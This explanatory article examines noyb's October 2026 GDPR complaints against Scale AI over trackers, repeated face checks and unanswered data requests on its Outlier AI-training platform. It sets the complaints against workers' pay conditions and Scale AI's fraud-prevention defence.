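# The accusation that Scale AI spies on its Outlier workers

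## Outlier, its workers and the complaints of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 noyb (the European Center for Digital Rights), a privacy non-profit in Vienna, filed five complaints against Scale AI, a US company that sells AI training data. Two went to Austria's data protection authority and one each to those of France, Italy and the Netherlands. The complaints concern Outlier, the online platform on which Scale AI pays freelancers to write prompts for chatbots, rank the answers and correct the mistakes. noyb alleges that Outlier tracks people as they work, makes them scan their faces repeatedly and ignores their requests for their own data. Scale AI rejects the allegations. No regulator had established any wrongdoing by 3 November, when Popular AI (2026) reviewed the dispute in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

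Euronews published *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) around midday on the day of the filing. Its headline echoes a question from Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a data protection lawyer at noyb. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes her from the group's announcement: "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?"

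Her question assumes that LinkedIn and Facebook do know, which is itself part of the allegation. noyb says that trackers (code on a web page that sends information about the visitor to the page's owner or to another company) ran on Outlier while people were doing paid tasks. How much a social network could work out about the task from what it received is a technical question, separate from the legal question of whether Scale AI had any right to send the information. The legal question arises even if the network could work out very little.

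Euronews' summary of the story refers to how Outlier tracks "its 900,000 workers". The number comes from noyb's announcement of the complaints, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, which puts the platform's workforce at more than 900,000. That count is worldwide, while the complaints rest on European law. As Popular AI points out, the number does not establish how many people Outlier allegedly monitored. noyb brought each of the five complaints on behalf of one worker.

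Between December 2025 and May 2026, four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data and got no answer, according to the complaints as described by Reuters, whose report is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). A worker's browser log from 22 May 2026 recorded the connections that the Dutch complaint relies on. On 15 October, the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works published *Surveillance at scale*, a study of Outlier that combines 35 interviews with technical and legal analysis. According to Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, DiPLab studies the working conditions of the people behind AI, and Reversing.Works does technical analysis to support union action for gig workers. Both groups later helped noyb with the complaints, as did Intérêt à Agir, a French association of lawyers and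 academics. The study and the complaints are not independent findings, since many of the same people worked on both.

Scale AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on 27 October. The next day it called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that it discloses its practices and that they require consent, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026).

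### Scale AI, its clients and Meta's stake

Scale AI's core business is data annotation, which means labelling data so that computer programs can learn from it. Contrary Research, a research site run by investors, gives the example of tagging pictures of cats as "cat" so that a program learns to tell cats from dogs. Scale AI is an intermediary between the firms that build AI and the people who do the labelling. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, classes it with Clickworker and Mercor as a crowdwork platform, where a large pool of people online complete tasks project by project. Outsourcing firms such as Appen and Sama, by contrast, typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Large technology companies buy from many of these suppliers at once. In SOMO's sample, Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

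Remotasks, an older Scale AI platform, attracted complaints about working conditions before Outlier did. SOMO lists accusations against it of workplace surveillance, and of low wages and long hours for workers in Kenya and the Philippines.

noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as clients of Scale AI, though the complaints themselves cite only Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Rijo reports that on 6 May 2026 Scale AI announced that the Department of War had raised the ceiling of its agreement with the company from $100 million to $500 million. Such clients' requirements are commercially sensitive. Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies about a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025).

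Meta, a client of Scale AI, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. As part of the deal, the founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's superintelligence laboratory, and Jason Droege, then chief strategy officer, became chief executive. Accounts of the price differ, though the difference does not affect the privacy dispute. Rijo gives $14.8 billion, the figure his own site reported at the time, which would value the whole company at about $30 billion. Redact's *Meta and Scale AI Used Gig Workers to Scrape Your Social Media*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives $14.3 billion, which would value it at about $29 billion.

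The stake does matter to Steinfeld Leiser's question, because Meta also owns Facebook. Meta orders training data from Outlier and owns almost half of the company that runs it. If noyb is right about the trackers, Meta also receives reports from Outlier's web pages through an advertising tool. That does not show that Meta uses these three connections together. A shareholder has no automatic access to a company's records about its workers, and data sent to an advertising system do not necessarily reach the people who train Meta's models.

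### Why chatbots need people

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word by training on an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not be a good answer. Developers therefore train the model further on material made by people. For some of this material, a person writes a prompt and the reply a good assistant should give, and the model learns to imitate the reply. For another part, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer can use many thousands of these judgements to train a second program, usually called a reward model, which scores any answer and learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

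The work has become harder as the models have improved. Only a chemist is likely to notice a plausible mistake in a reaction, for example. AFP found Outlier advertising for experts in biology, in Malay and in computer coding in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. The need for expertise explains why so many Outlier workers have university degrees, and why the platform has reason to check that account holders have the skills they claim.

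### From the worker's screen to the client's model

If a client wants its chatbot to get better at physics, Scale AI sets up a project and Outlier divides it into tasks. To join, a worker must already have an account, which may have required an identity document, and some projects ask for one separately. The worker may also have to learn instructions. A British worker whom AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* calls John spent about 12 hours on training and 36 on paid work in his first three months. Outlier did not pay for the training, so a wage of $15 an hour came to little more than $11.

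Tasks appear in batches that several workers see at the same time, and each task goes to whoever clicks on it first. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next will come, and Outlier does not pay them for the wait. These details come from Carrer, who spoke to a woman she calls Clara, who had been on the platform for two years. The people interviewed for the October study said that a task usually had a limit of around twenty minutes and that Outlier halved the pay of anyone who overran. Clara said the same, and added that she finished each task as fast as she could so that others would not take the next one.

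Once the task is open, the worker might write a physics problem, read two answers from a chatbot, mark the better one, explain the choice and correct an error in the working. The worker then submits the task and looks for another. Scale AI collects the results of thousands of these tasks and supplies them to the client, which uses them to train or test its model.

The worker may never learn whose model a task was for. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that companies in this trade commonly assign tasks without naming the client or the purpose, to protect trade secrets, and warn workers not to talk about the work. If noyb's allegation about the trackers is true, a social network could be receiving details of a task page while the worker does not know who ordered the task.

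Pay on Outlier varies too widely for one worker's experience to represent everyone's. A journalist who spoke to Nieman Lab worked nearly full time on Outlier projects for about $35 an hour, and liked the arrangement enough to recommend it. According to Bot Mutiny, Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks within 24 hours. At twenty minutes each, 200 tasks would take almost 67 hours, so the bonuses must have been for much shorter tasks than those Clara described.

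### Who might see what

The client buys the finished work, such as a physics problem, a ranking or a correction. The dispute is over the information about the worker and their session that is created along the way. Several parties might each hold a different part of this information.

| Party | Its role on Outlier | What it might learn about a worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale AI | Runs the platform, distributes the tasks and pays for them | Name, contact details, background, tasks done; on certain projects, regular pictures of the screen |
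| Clients, such as Meta or OpenAI | Order training data and buy the results | Whatever the submitted work itself reveals |
| Advertising networks: LinkedIn, Facebook, TikTok | Supply pixels, which are trackers that report page visits to the network | Allegedly, IP address, identifiers and details of the page |
| Analytics suppliers, such as Fullstory, Sprig and Datadog | Supply tools that record how people use a website or how well it runs | Allegedly, similar technical data; in Fullstory's case also cursor movements and typing |
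| Persona | Compares an identity document with a selfie or face video | The document and the face |

Scale AI acknowledges part of the first row. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* tells workers that the company may know that they "undertook and/or completed a task" for a customer, information it needs to pay them. noyb's more serious charge concerns the recipients in later rows, which neither order the work nor pay for it.

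Popular AI warns against treating trackers, screen pictures and face checks as a single monitoring system, because they collect different things and may need different legal justifications. The evidence for each also has to be considered separately. A browser log that shows a connection to LinkedIn proves nothing about Persona, and a promise from Scale AI about its own tool for capturing workers' screens does not bind the makers of the trackers. The tools may also serve different purposes. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training. A face check is an obvious way to find out whether the person at the keyboard is the person who signed up, whereas a TikTok pixel does not check identity.

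According to Carrer's account of the October study, the software on Outlier also sends data to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. noyb lists both as clients. But a company can both sell a software service to Scale AI and buy training data from it, so a connection to OpenAI's servers would not by itself mean that OpenAI was watching the people who worked on its projects.

### The terms of European data protection law

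The complaints are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which protects freelancers as well as employees. noyb argues that platforms often wrongly treat their workers as self-employed, but its complaints do not depend on this being true.

Personal data are any information about a living person who can be identified from it, either alone or in combination with other information. A name qualifies, and so can an IP address or the number that a tracker assigns to a browser. The law therefore also covers someone who does tasks under a username. A regulator here is the national authority that enforces the GDPR: the CNIL in France, the Garante in Italy, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in the Netherlands and the Datenschutzbehörde in Austria.

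The law assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A controller is the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data, and it must be able to justify that use. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and on its instructions. An analytics supplier that measures Outlier's traffic only for Scale AI would normally be a processor. An advertising network that also uses the data it receives for its own purposes is a controller for that use.

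noyb directs all five complaints at one company, Scale AI, Inc., of San Francisco. Scale AI, in a privacy policy for its own staff and job applicants, describes the people who do tasks as independent contractors of another company, Smart Ecosystem, Inc., "and/or its subsidiaries". The name on the contract does not settle who the controller is. What counts is which company decided to put the trackers on the site and to require the face checks.

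Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. One is performance of a contract, which covers, for example, the bank details needed to pay a worker. The argument over Outlier is largely about two others, consent and legitimate interests. Consent is a person's free, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement, which they give by a clear action and can later withdraw. Legitimate interests covers a use that is necessary for a genuine interest of the controller or of someone else, provided that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. A controller that relies on this ground does not need the person's agreement, but it has to identify the interest and show that this particular use of data serves it. The GDPR itself recognises preventing fraud as such an interest, but Scale AI would probably have to name a different one for a pixel that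 reports page visits to an advertising network.

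## The case against Scale AI

noyb and its partners accuse Scale AI of monitoring people in ways that no European employer could get away with. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, makes the comparison in noyb's announcement. He calls platform work "fertile ground for a whole new type of workplace surveillance", which in his view survives only because it is deliberately opaque. Suppose that a bank's clerks approved loans on a web page that told TikTok whenever they opened a file. Their union would object, and the bank would struggle to explain what TikTok had to do with loans. According to the accusers, Outlier does something similar to people who have no employment contract, and who must also scan their faces if they want to earn anything.

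### The organisations behind the complaints

Legal complaints about privacy are noyb's main business, and Scale AI is one of its many targets. Its website counts 890 cases so far, 408 of them pending. The work on Outlier began outside noyb, in AI-WORLd, a project that DiPLab, Reversing.Works and Intérêt à Agir set up together. *AI Workers' rights litigation*, a conference abstract by Le Bonniec and Antonio Casilli, describes a three-step plan. Casilli is also a sociologist, and both men work at Télécom Paris, an engineering school.

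The researchers would first interview 30 workers in 12 EU countries and collect more than 50 internal training documents. A technical analysis would then examine whether the platform collected or passed on personal data in ways that might infringe the GDPR. Finally, the partners would start legal actions across the EU. Intérêt à Agir specialises in such strategic litigation, which aims to influence the law or an industry as well as help the claimant. The partners also wanted two workers to join as researchers, an idea taken from the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers study their own workplaces. A grant from the European AI & Society Fund supports the work.

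The decision to litigate came before much of the evidence. When Le Bonniec and Casilli wrote their abstract, they had completed 27 interviews and the technical analysis was still under way, yet they expected legal action to begin within about two months. One stated aim was to "evidence the abusive data collection practices around the AI industry", which assumes the abuse exists. However, they left open whether any infringement had occurred, and described the technical analysis as a way to find out.

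Campaigning lawyers often prepare test cases like this, and the partners were open about it. But it affects how to read the study, because researchers who hope to find claimants have a reason to seek out workers with grievances and less reason to dwell on those who are content. This matters less for browser logs, which a regulator can compare with Scale AI's own records.

Press coverage is not a fully independent check on the researchers either. Rojas investigated the wider trade for AFP in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, and Casilli supplied contacts and some early theoretical input. More than 30 national outlets published the article.

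### What the workers described

*Surveillance at scale* draws on 35 interviews, five more than the partners had planned. The day after the study appeared, Nag (2026) wrote in *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata*, an article for the Norwegian daily *Klassekampen*, that AI companies were stealing sensitive information from their own workers. The researchers' charge, as Carrer reports it, is the narrower one that Outlier's software sends data to other companies without telling workers enough about it and without their valid, explicit consent.

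Much of the study is about pay and working time. Most of the interviewees have university degrees and live in countries with a high cost of living. According to Carrer, they earned about €1,200 a month on average, some 30% less than the cost of living. They remembered social media advertisements promising up to $30 or $40 an hour. At those rates, €1,200 would be roughly 30 to 50 hours of paid work a month, or around ten hours a week. The average alone could mean that many of them worked part-time by choice, earned less per hour than advertised, or could not get enough tasks. The interviews point mostly to a shortage of tasks and to the unpaid hours around them.

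Batches of tasks appear without warning, so anyone who wants one has to be at the screen, and Carrer writes of workers who spend hours waiting there. That time is unpaid, so a surplus of workers costs Scale AI very little and probably gets a client's batch finished sooner. The waiting lowers the workers' effective pay, so someone who waits one unpaid hour for every two hours of work at $30 an hour earns $20 for each hour at the computer.

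Halving the pay for late tasks can reduce the hourly rate further. If a 20-minute task pays $10, a worker who needs 25 minutes gets $5, and the rate falls from $30 an hour to $12. A worker who stops to check a doubtful fact may therefore earn less than one who doesn't.

Outlier's job advertisements still offer flexible work from anywhere, at any time and with no minimum hours. This is true in that nobody has to log in, but Carrer calls it false flexibility because workers' income depends on logging in when tasks are available and getting to them before others do. She compares Outlier's workers with food couriers, who also compete for jobs through an app.

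Some people find the arrangement flexible, including the journalist who recommended it to Nieman Lab's readers. Clara, the former Outlier worker whom Carrer interviewed, started when she was a student with no other job and was moving house. She needed money for rent and for going out with friends. It suited her to fit the work around her studies, but because she needed the money, she had little room to refuse Outlier's conditions.

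Unpaid waiting is common elsewhere in the industry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the non-profit TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Two thirds of those surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. More than half of the workers whose tasks had estimated times felt that the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately.

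These figures do not measure conditions on Outlier, and one of the bodies that collected them campaigns for such workers. But they make the European accounts more believable, because people in another country who worked for other companies described much the same problems. They also suggest that many of the things the interviewees disliked are normal for the industry, so the accusers' case against Scale AI in particular depends on the monitoring.

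According to Carrer, the study concludes that an automated system assigns Outlier's work using data on performance and behaviour that Outlier collects during tasks without consent. If this is right, the monitoring affects what workers can earn. Someone whom the system rates as slow might see fewer tasks without learning why.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with workers racing to click on a task first, since a race leaves less for an algorithm to decide. Both could be true if the software chooses who sees each batch and those workers then race for the tasks. Interviews can establish what appeared on a worker's screen, but only Scale AI knows why it appeared.

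### How much 35 interviews can establish

Thirty-five interviews are few for a workforce that noyb puts at more than 900,000, but they can be enough to discover that a practice exists. If one worker in ten had a particular experience, a random sample of 35 people would include at least one of those workers more than 97% of the time. When people who don't know each other describe the same penalty for late work, the penalty is probably real. Interviews are also the only way to learn how it feels to race strangers for a twenty-minute task.

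These interviews are poor evidence of how common a practice is. If half of 35 randomly chosen workers reported something, the true share could plausibly be between a third and two thirds. People who agree to a long interview about their working conditions are not a random sample, and those with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The interviewees also worked in Europe, while Outlier's workforce is worldwide. The €1,200 figure therefore describes only these 35 people and can't be scaled up to the whole platform.

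noyb's complaints do not depend on such a calculation. A regulator can find that Scale AI broke the law in its treatment of one Dutch worker without knowing how many others had the same experience. The number matters later, if the regulator decides on a fine, because the GDPR lists the number of people affected among the things it must consider.

A website usually sends much the same code to everyone who opens the same page, so one browser log may show what happened to thousands of visitors, although a visitor's cookie choices can change which trackers load. A regulator trying to establish whether the trackers existed could therefore learn more from a few good logs than from another hundred interviews. The logs are of little use for judging whether workers felt free to refuse the trackers.

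### Five complaints against one company

According to Rijo, noyb numbered its complaints C109-01 (France), C109-02 and C109-03 (Austria), C109-04 (Italy) and C109-05 (the Netherlands). All five have the same structure. noyb has blacked out the workers' names and addresses and several dates in the published versions.

The five workers filed their complaints under Article 77 of the GDPR, which lets people complain to the regulator in the country where they live or work. noyb represents them under Article 80(1), which lets people have a suitable non-profit act for them. noyb objects to the whole system of surveillance, but it had to find individuals who had been through it because an organisation can complain without a person's mandate only where national law permits it.

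Each complaint objects to the trackers, the face checks and the unanswered access requests. Carrer reports 16 pieces of monitoring software for the study, while Bot Mutiny reports up to 19 trackers for the complaints. Bot Mutiny also reports that the complaints describe the face checks as invasive and repeated without explanation.

The grievances do not include pay or unpaid hours of waiting. The GDPR gives nobody a right to a minimum wage, so a privacy regulator cannot order one. The grievances also leave out Scale AI's own screen-monitoring tool. The trackers make a better case for noyb, although a report that someone opened a page seems less intrusive than regular pictures of a screen. They run in the background, and some belong to companies that have no part in the work. Workers start the screen-monitoring tool themselves, and Scale AI has published a notice about it.

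noyb wants the regulators to fine Scale AI and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, as Bot Mutiny reports from Reuters. A fine would go to the state. The five workers would receive none of it, and anyone who wanted compensation would normally have to go to court. For people who still work on Outlier, an examination of the task system might be worth more. It could force Scale AI to explain what its software takes into account, which 35 interviews could not reveal.

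### The argument step by step

Stripped of its details, the accusers' argument has four premises:

- Workers depend on Outlier for income.
- Outlier collects more information about them than the work requires.
- Scale AI does not properly tell them what it collects or who receives it.
- They cannot refuse without losing paid work.

The accusers conclude that the monitoring is unlawful. Scale AI would need different evidence to answer each premise of their argument.

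Dependence on Outlier is the premise that varies most from person to person. Clara needed the money for her rent. Someone with a salary and a few spare evenings does not depend on the platform in the same way, so a regulator will probably look at the circumstances of each of the five workers. Dependence is not itself evidence of a breach, but it matters because it makes refusing hard, and the law doubts an agreement that a person could not realistically refuse.

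The dispute over consent therefore centres on the claim that workers cannot refuse. A Scale AI notice reported by Popular AI partly supports this claim. Under the notice, a worker who declines screen monitoring cannot start or continue a paid session on a project that requires it, but is not removed from Outlier. How serious the loss of a project is depends on whether other tasks are available, and the interviewees say that they often were not. The notice covers only the screen-monitoring tool, so to win on the trackers, noyb has to show that workers had no real choice about those as well.

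The disputes over trackers and face checks both concern whether Outlier collects more data than it needs, and the accusers' case is much stronger on the trackers. A worker can write a physics problem just as well without LinkedIn receiving data about it. Steinfeld Leiser, noyb's lawyer, says that such tracking "really goes against all reasonable expectations", and it is hard to imagine a worker who would have expected it. Few people would deny that a platform may want to know who its workers are, so the accusers' best argument against the face checks is that they are repeated. The accusers have to persuade a regulator that a second or fifth check adds too little to justify another video of the same face.

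Outlier's privacy policy of March 2026 mentions pixels, face measurements and the sharing of data with advertising networks, as Popular AI notes, so the premise that workers are not properly informed cannot mean that Scale AI told them nothing. The accusers' better argument is that workers cannot learn from a general policy what happened to their own data. A physics tutor in Vienna might read that information may go to advertising networks without learning that a particular network received the address of the page she was working on. An access request is the legal means of finding that out, so if Scale AI left such requests unanswered, even a worker who had read the whole policy might not know.

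The accusers do not need all four premises for every grievance. A pixel could be unlawful even if Scale AI had described it perfectly, because telling people about a use of their data does not create a legal ground for it. A necessary face check could still break the rules if nobody explained it. Failing to answer an access request would be a breach even if the monitoring was not excessive and the worker relied very little on Outlier.

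The argument also assumes that the GDPR applies to Scale AI, Inc., and that this company is the controller. If either assumption is wrong, proving everything else would lead to a finding against another company or to no finding at all.

### What each partner hopes to gain

noyb wants regulators to enforce privacy law, and a narrow victory would count as a success. If Scale AI removed the pixels, cut back the face checks and answered its mail, most of the complaints would have done their job. Clara's successors would still wait for the next batch without pay.

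That result would disappoint DiPLab, which studies working conditions. Le Bonniec's complaint is about a form of employment, and the trackers are one symptom of it. noyb shares some of this view and notes in its announcement that platforms organise the work of more than 40 million people, but its five complaints do not address employment. Le Bonniec and Casilli hope to use data protection to address it indirectly, by encouraging trade unions to represent platform workers under the GDPR. A union that obtained its members' data could see how the platform distributes work and then bargain over it.

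AI-WORLd has the more ambitious aim of holding clients responsible. The abstract refers to "end-clients using AI services" whose training broke EU law. That could mean developers such as Meta and OpenAI, which buy the data. Read literally, it could also include a European bank or retailer that uses the finished chatbot. The second reading would help explain why the partners planned to use duty of care laws alongside the GDPR. These laws make large companies take responsibility for abuses in their supply chains. The French one, passed in 2017, is aimed at companies based in France, so it is better suited to a case against a French bank than to one against Meta.

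The partners have reasons to look beyond Scale AI. SOMO describes a series of disputes in which a supplier employed the workers but the work was for a large technology company. In 2025 *Equal Times* reported that workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI complained of pay below the legal minimum. In January 2026 workers went on strike at the Dublin offices of Covalen, which provides services for Meta, including AI training. If every such dispute stops at the supplier, the client can carry on as before or switch to another supplier.

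Even if noyb won on every point, that would not establish that clients are liable. Clients buy the finished work, and a ranking of two chatbot answers does not become unlawful because the page where someone made it had a LinkedIn pixel. Scale AI also says that it does not use workers' personal data to train its customers' models. To hold a client liable under the GDPR, the partners would need evidence that the client was involved in the monitoring, such as a contract requiring particular checks on the people who did its tasks. The client might then share responsibility for those checks as a joint controller.

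## Scale AI's defence

Popular AI reports that Scale AI, in its reply to Reuters of 28 October, said that it verifies and monitors workers to prevent fraud, keep clients' information confidential and pay people correctly. The company also said that it does not sell workers' personal data or use that data to train clients' models. More generally, it said that the claims are inaccurate and that workers know about its practices and agree to them. Rijo reports that it gave the same general answer to The Register, a technology news site.

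This reply calls the claims inaccurate, but it also says that workers knew about the practices and agreed to them, which accepts that the practices exist. As reported, Scale AI did not specify which facts noyb had got wrong. It did not deny that a LinkedIn or TikTok pixel ran on Outlier, and it did not say whether it had answered the four workers who asked for their data. If it failed to answer them, having told workers about its practices would not be a defence.

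Scale AI's short reply is not an admission, though, since the company may have to argue its case before four regulators and has little reason to show journalists its evidence first. Most of the arguments in its favour come from the nature of its business and from Outlier's legal pages.

### Why clients care how the work is done

A client that orders physics answers from physicists wants knowledge its own model lacks. If a worker pastes the question into another company's chatbot and submits the reply, the client has paid for an expert but received an answer it could have got from the chatbot for almost nothing. The client's model may also learn mistakes typical of that chatbot. The client may even have a legal problem, because AI developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers from using the output to build competing models.

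Cheating is even harder to spot when the task is to choose the better of two answers. The worker submits a click and perhaps a sentence of explanation, and the click looks the same whether the worker or a chatbot made the choice. If workers let a chatbot choose, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences instead of people's. A chatbot that favours long answers would push the client's model towards long answers, and the client might not find out why.

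Checking the finished work is expensive. If workers pasted 5% of the answers from a chatbot in a project of 10,000 tasks at $10 each, Scale AI might have to pay a second expert to read all 10,000 answers to find those 500. That could double the $100,000 bill, and the expert might still not recognise a correct, well-written answer as a chatbot's. A screenshot showing a chatbot open next to the task is much cheaper evidence.

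The client also needs to know who did the work. A client who asks for chemists gains little if the chemist who passed the entry test has sold the account. AlgorithmWatch's reporting on the trade in accounts suggests this is a real risk.

Clients also worry that leaks could help their competitors. Workers may see answers from an unreleased model, and a screenshot on social media could show competitors what the model does well and where it fails. The project's instructions might be just as useful, since they reveal what the developer is trying to improve. Scale AI sells to several competing developers, so it has to convince each one that its projects will stay secret.

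Scale AI can threaten to make workers pay for a leak, but that gives its clients little protection. Martisiute writes in *Is Outlier AI a Scam?*, an article on a data-removal service's blog, that Outlier's terms make workers cover claims arising from breaches of confidentiality, among other things. Someone who earns $30 an hour could not compensate an AI developer for the exposure of an unreleased model. Scale AI therefore has good reason to try to prevent leaks or catch them early.

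Paying workers correctly is the simplest of the three reasons. If a project pays by the hour, some people will leave the timer running while they do something else. A record of the session lets Scale AI compare the hours claimed with what happened on the screen. It could also help an honest worker show that a slow task took 25 minutes.

### The screen-monitoring tool

Scale AI told Reuters that the tool that captures workers' screens on certain projects also records their time, EconoTimes reports. Popular AI describes a notice dated 19 August 2026 that explains how the tool works. When workers start it, the browser prompts them to choose which screen or window to share. The tool then takes an image about once a minute and, in some circumstances, records video.

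A three-hour session would produce about 180 images. If each task took twenty minutes, the worker would finish nine, and Scale AI would have about twenty images of each.

Scale AI warns in the notice that captures can include other tabs, notifications, personal content and information about other people. A notification that stays on the screen for five seconds has about a one in twelve chance of appearing in a picture. If ten arrive at different times during the session, the chance of capturing at least one is nearly 60%. Video that ran throughout the session would capture all ten. Workers can reduce the risk by closing private windows and silencing notifications before they begin, but the people who message them cannot take these precautions.

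Scale AI says the tool cannot record the webcam, the microphone, or keystrokes that don't appear on the screen. It should therefore not capture a password displayed as dots, but it might capture a message to a friend in an open window.

Scale AI deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. It can keep video for 90 days, also with exceptions. Someone who worked fifteen hours a week on monitored projects would have about 900 images in the company's files at any time.

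Quick deletion is good for privacy, but it makes the images less useful to a worker in a dispute about pay. A worker who notices two weeks later that an hour is missing may find that the images of it are gone. Workers may need those images because Scale AI can withhold pay or suspend an account based on automated detections, in severe cases after a single capture.

The tool is also easy to get around. A worker can use a phone to put the question to a chatbot or to photograph an unreleased model's answer, and neither will appear in the pictures. The tool probably catches careless cheats and discourages some others, which may be enough to make it worthwhile for Scale AI.

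Even so, this is the best documented part of the defence. The tool has a stated purpose, workers can see when they start it, and the notice includes limits that a regulator could check, so it is hard to call this secret surveillance. But noyb's complaints do not challenge the screen-monitoring tool, so Scale AI gains little in these cases from having explained it. The notice also dates from almost three months after the browser log in the Dutch complaint, so it cannot show what that worker knew at the time.

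The notice also complicates Scale AI's public statement about consent. In the notice, the company says that its legal ground for screen monitoring under the GDPR is legitimate interests, not consent.

### What workers could have read

Scale AI has a better reply to the charge that it hid the advertising trackers. By July 2024, Outlier had disclosed in its privacy policy that it shared workers' personal information with social media and advertising networks so that it could advertise on other companies' platforms and websites. The clause is almost unchanged in the 24 September 2025 version, and Popular AI found the same practice described in the March 2026 version. Anyone who joined in the past two years could have read about it before signing up.

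The 2024 and 2025 versions also state that Outlier uses cookies and pixels to automatically collect a person's IP address, browser or device type, operating system, device identifiers and the previous website they visited. Under the March 2026 policy, Scale AI can keep data from identity checks for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the platform, far longer than it keeps an ordinary screenshot.

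Clients may learn more about workers than the finished tasks reveal. In 2024 Outlier said it might share personal information with a client to show that it had confirmed a worker's identity. By September 2025 it had added another purpose, matching workers with projects, and a list of what it might share: name, location, biography, education, languages, skills and other details from a CV or from activity on the platform. A client could therefore know the name of a worker who did not know the client's name.

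The September 2025 policy does not name the advertising networks that receive the data, and refers readers to a separate cookie policy. Its list of automatically collected information also omits cursor movements and typing, which the French complaint says Fullstory recorded. Scale AI could reply that the list gives only examples, and that the policy mentions information about how people use the platform elsewhere.

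A table in the same policy, which lists the kinds of information Scale AI may use for each purpose, causes a further difficulty. To promote its services, the company may use registration details and automatically collected information, among other things. That row omits "your activity", a category that includes the tasks a person has done and that appears in the rows for security and for improving products. If the March 2026 version has the same table, and a pixel sent TikTok information about which task a worker had open, Scale AI would have to argue that the address of a task page is automatically collected information and not a record of activity, which is a possible reading but one that few workers would have guessed.

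Outlier's cookie policy may help the company more than its privacy policy does. *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post that consists largely of an analysis by ChatGPT, describes a consent tool that lets visitors choose between functional, analytical and targeting cookies. Functional cookies typically remember settings such as the language, analytical ones measure how people use a site, and targeting ones serve advertising. A worker who accepted targeting cookies would have agreed to something much more specific than a general privacy policy.

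The tool could also damage the defence. If a worker refused targeting cookies and the LinkedIn pixel ran anyway, Scale AI would have offered a choice and then ignored it. Sites that use such tools normally record each visitor's choices, so the company should be able to show what the five workers clicked. If they all accepted, publishing the redacted records would strengthen its case considerably.

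### Whether Scale AI sells the data

Scale AI's statement that it does not sell personal data can be true even if it sends data to advertising networks. A company that uses a Facebook pixel usually pays Facebook to show its advertisements, and sends Facebook information about visitors so that the advertisements reach the right people. Since nobody pays the company for that information, it is not selling the data in the everyday sense.

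California, where Scale AI has its headquarters, defines the sale of personal information more broadly. A company sells the information if it exchanges it for money or anything else of value, which can include better advertising or analytics. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general had treated such an exchange as a sale. The law protects California residents, so it would not help a worker in Vienna, but the meaning of "we do not sell your data" depends on which definition of a sale is used.

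In the September 2025 policy, Outlier makes a narrower promise than the one in the press statement. It says it does not "sell, lease, trade, or profit from" verification data, meaning the images, recordings and face measurements from identity checks. It makes no such promise there about other information, such as a worker's IP address or device identifier. The wording closely follows an Illinois law on biometric data, which may explain why the promise covers only verification data.

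Whether Scale AI sells personal data matters little under the GDPR, which has no special rule for sales. The company needs a legal ground to pass personal data to LinkedIn whether or not LinkedIn pays for them. Scale AI's statement reassures people who fear that the company trades in their details, but it does not answer noyb's complaint about the trackers.

Scale AI also promises not to train clients' models on workers' data. But clients receive the work so that they can train models on it, and some of that work can be personal. According to the September 2025 policy, what workers submit may include information about their voice, face and eyes. If a project asks people to record themselves reading sentences aloud, the recording is both the product and personal data. Scale AI presumably means that it does not use registration details, identity documents or activity logs for training. That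 would be an important assurance, but the policy allows the company to use registration and activity data to develop and test improvements to clients' products.

### Advertising networks on a work platform

Scale AI has good reasons to know what workers are doing, since it has to prevent fraud, protect secrecy and pay people correctly. These reasons don't explain why LinkedIn, Facebook or TikTok should know too. Scale AI can't use a TikTok pixel to detect whether a worker pasted an answer from a chatbot, and it doesn't need LinkedIn to calculate wages.

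The company could make a better argument for some of the other tools. A session replay from a supplier such as Fullstory might show whether a worker typed an answer over fifteen minutes or pasted it in one go, which is useful evidence of cheating. It might also show where a faulty page stops people from submitting their work. Outlier's policies require service providers to handle personal data on its behalf and under contract, but Scale AI tells workers that it does not control how advertising networks use the information and takes no responsibility for it.

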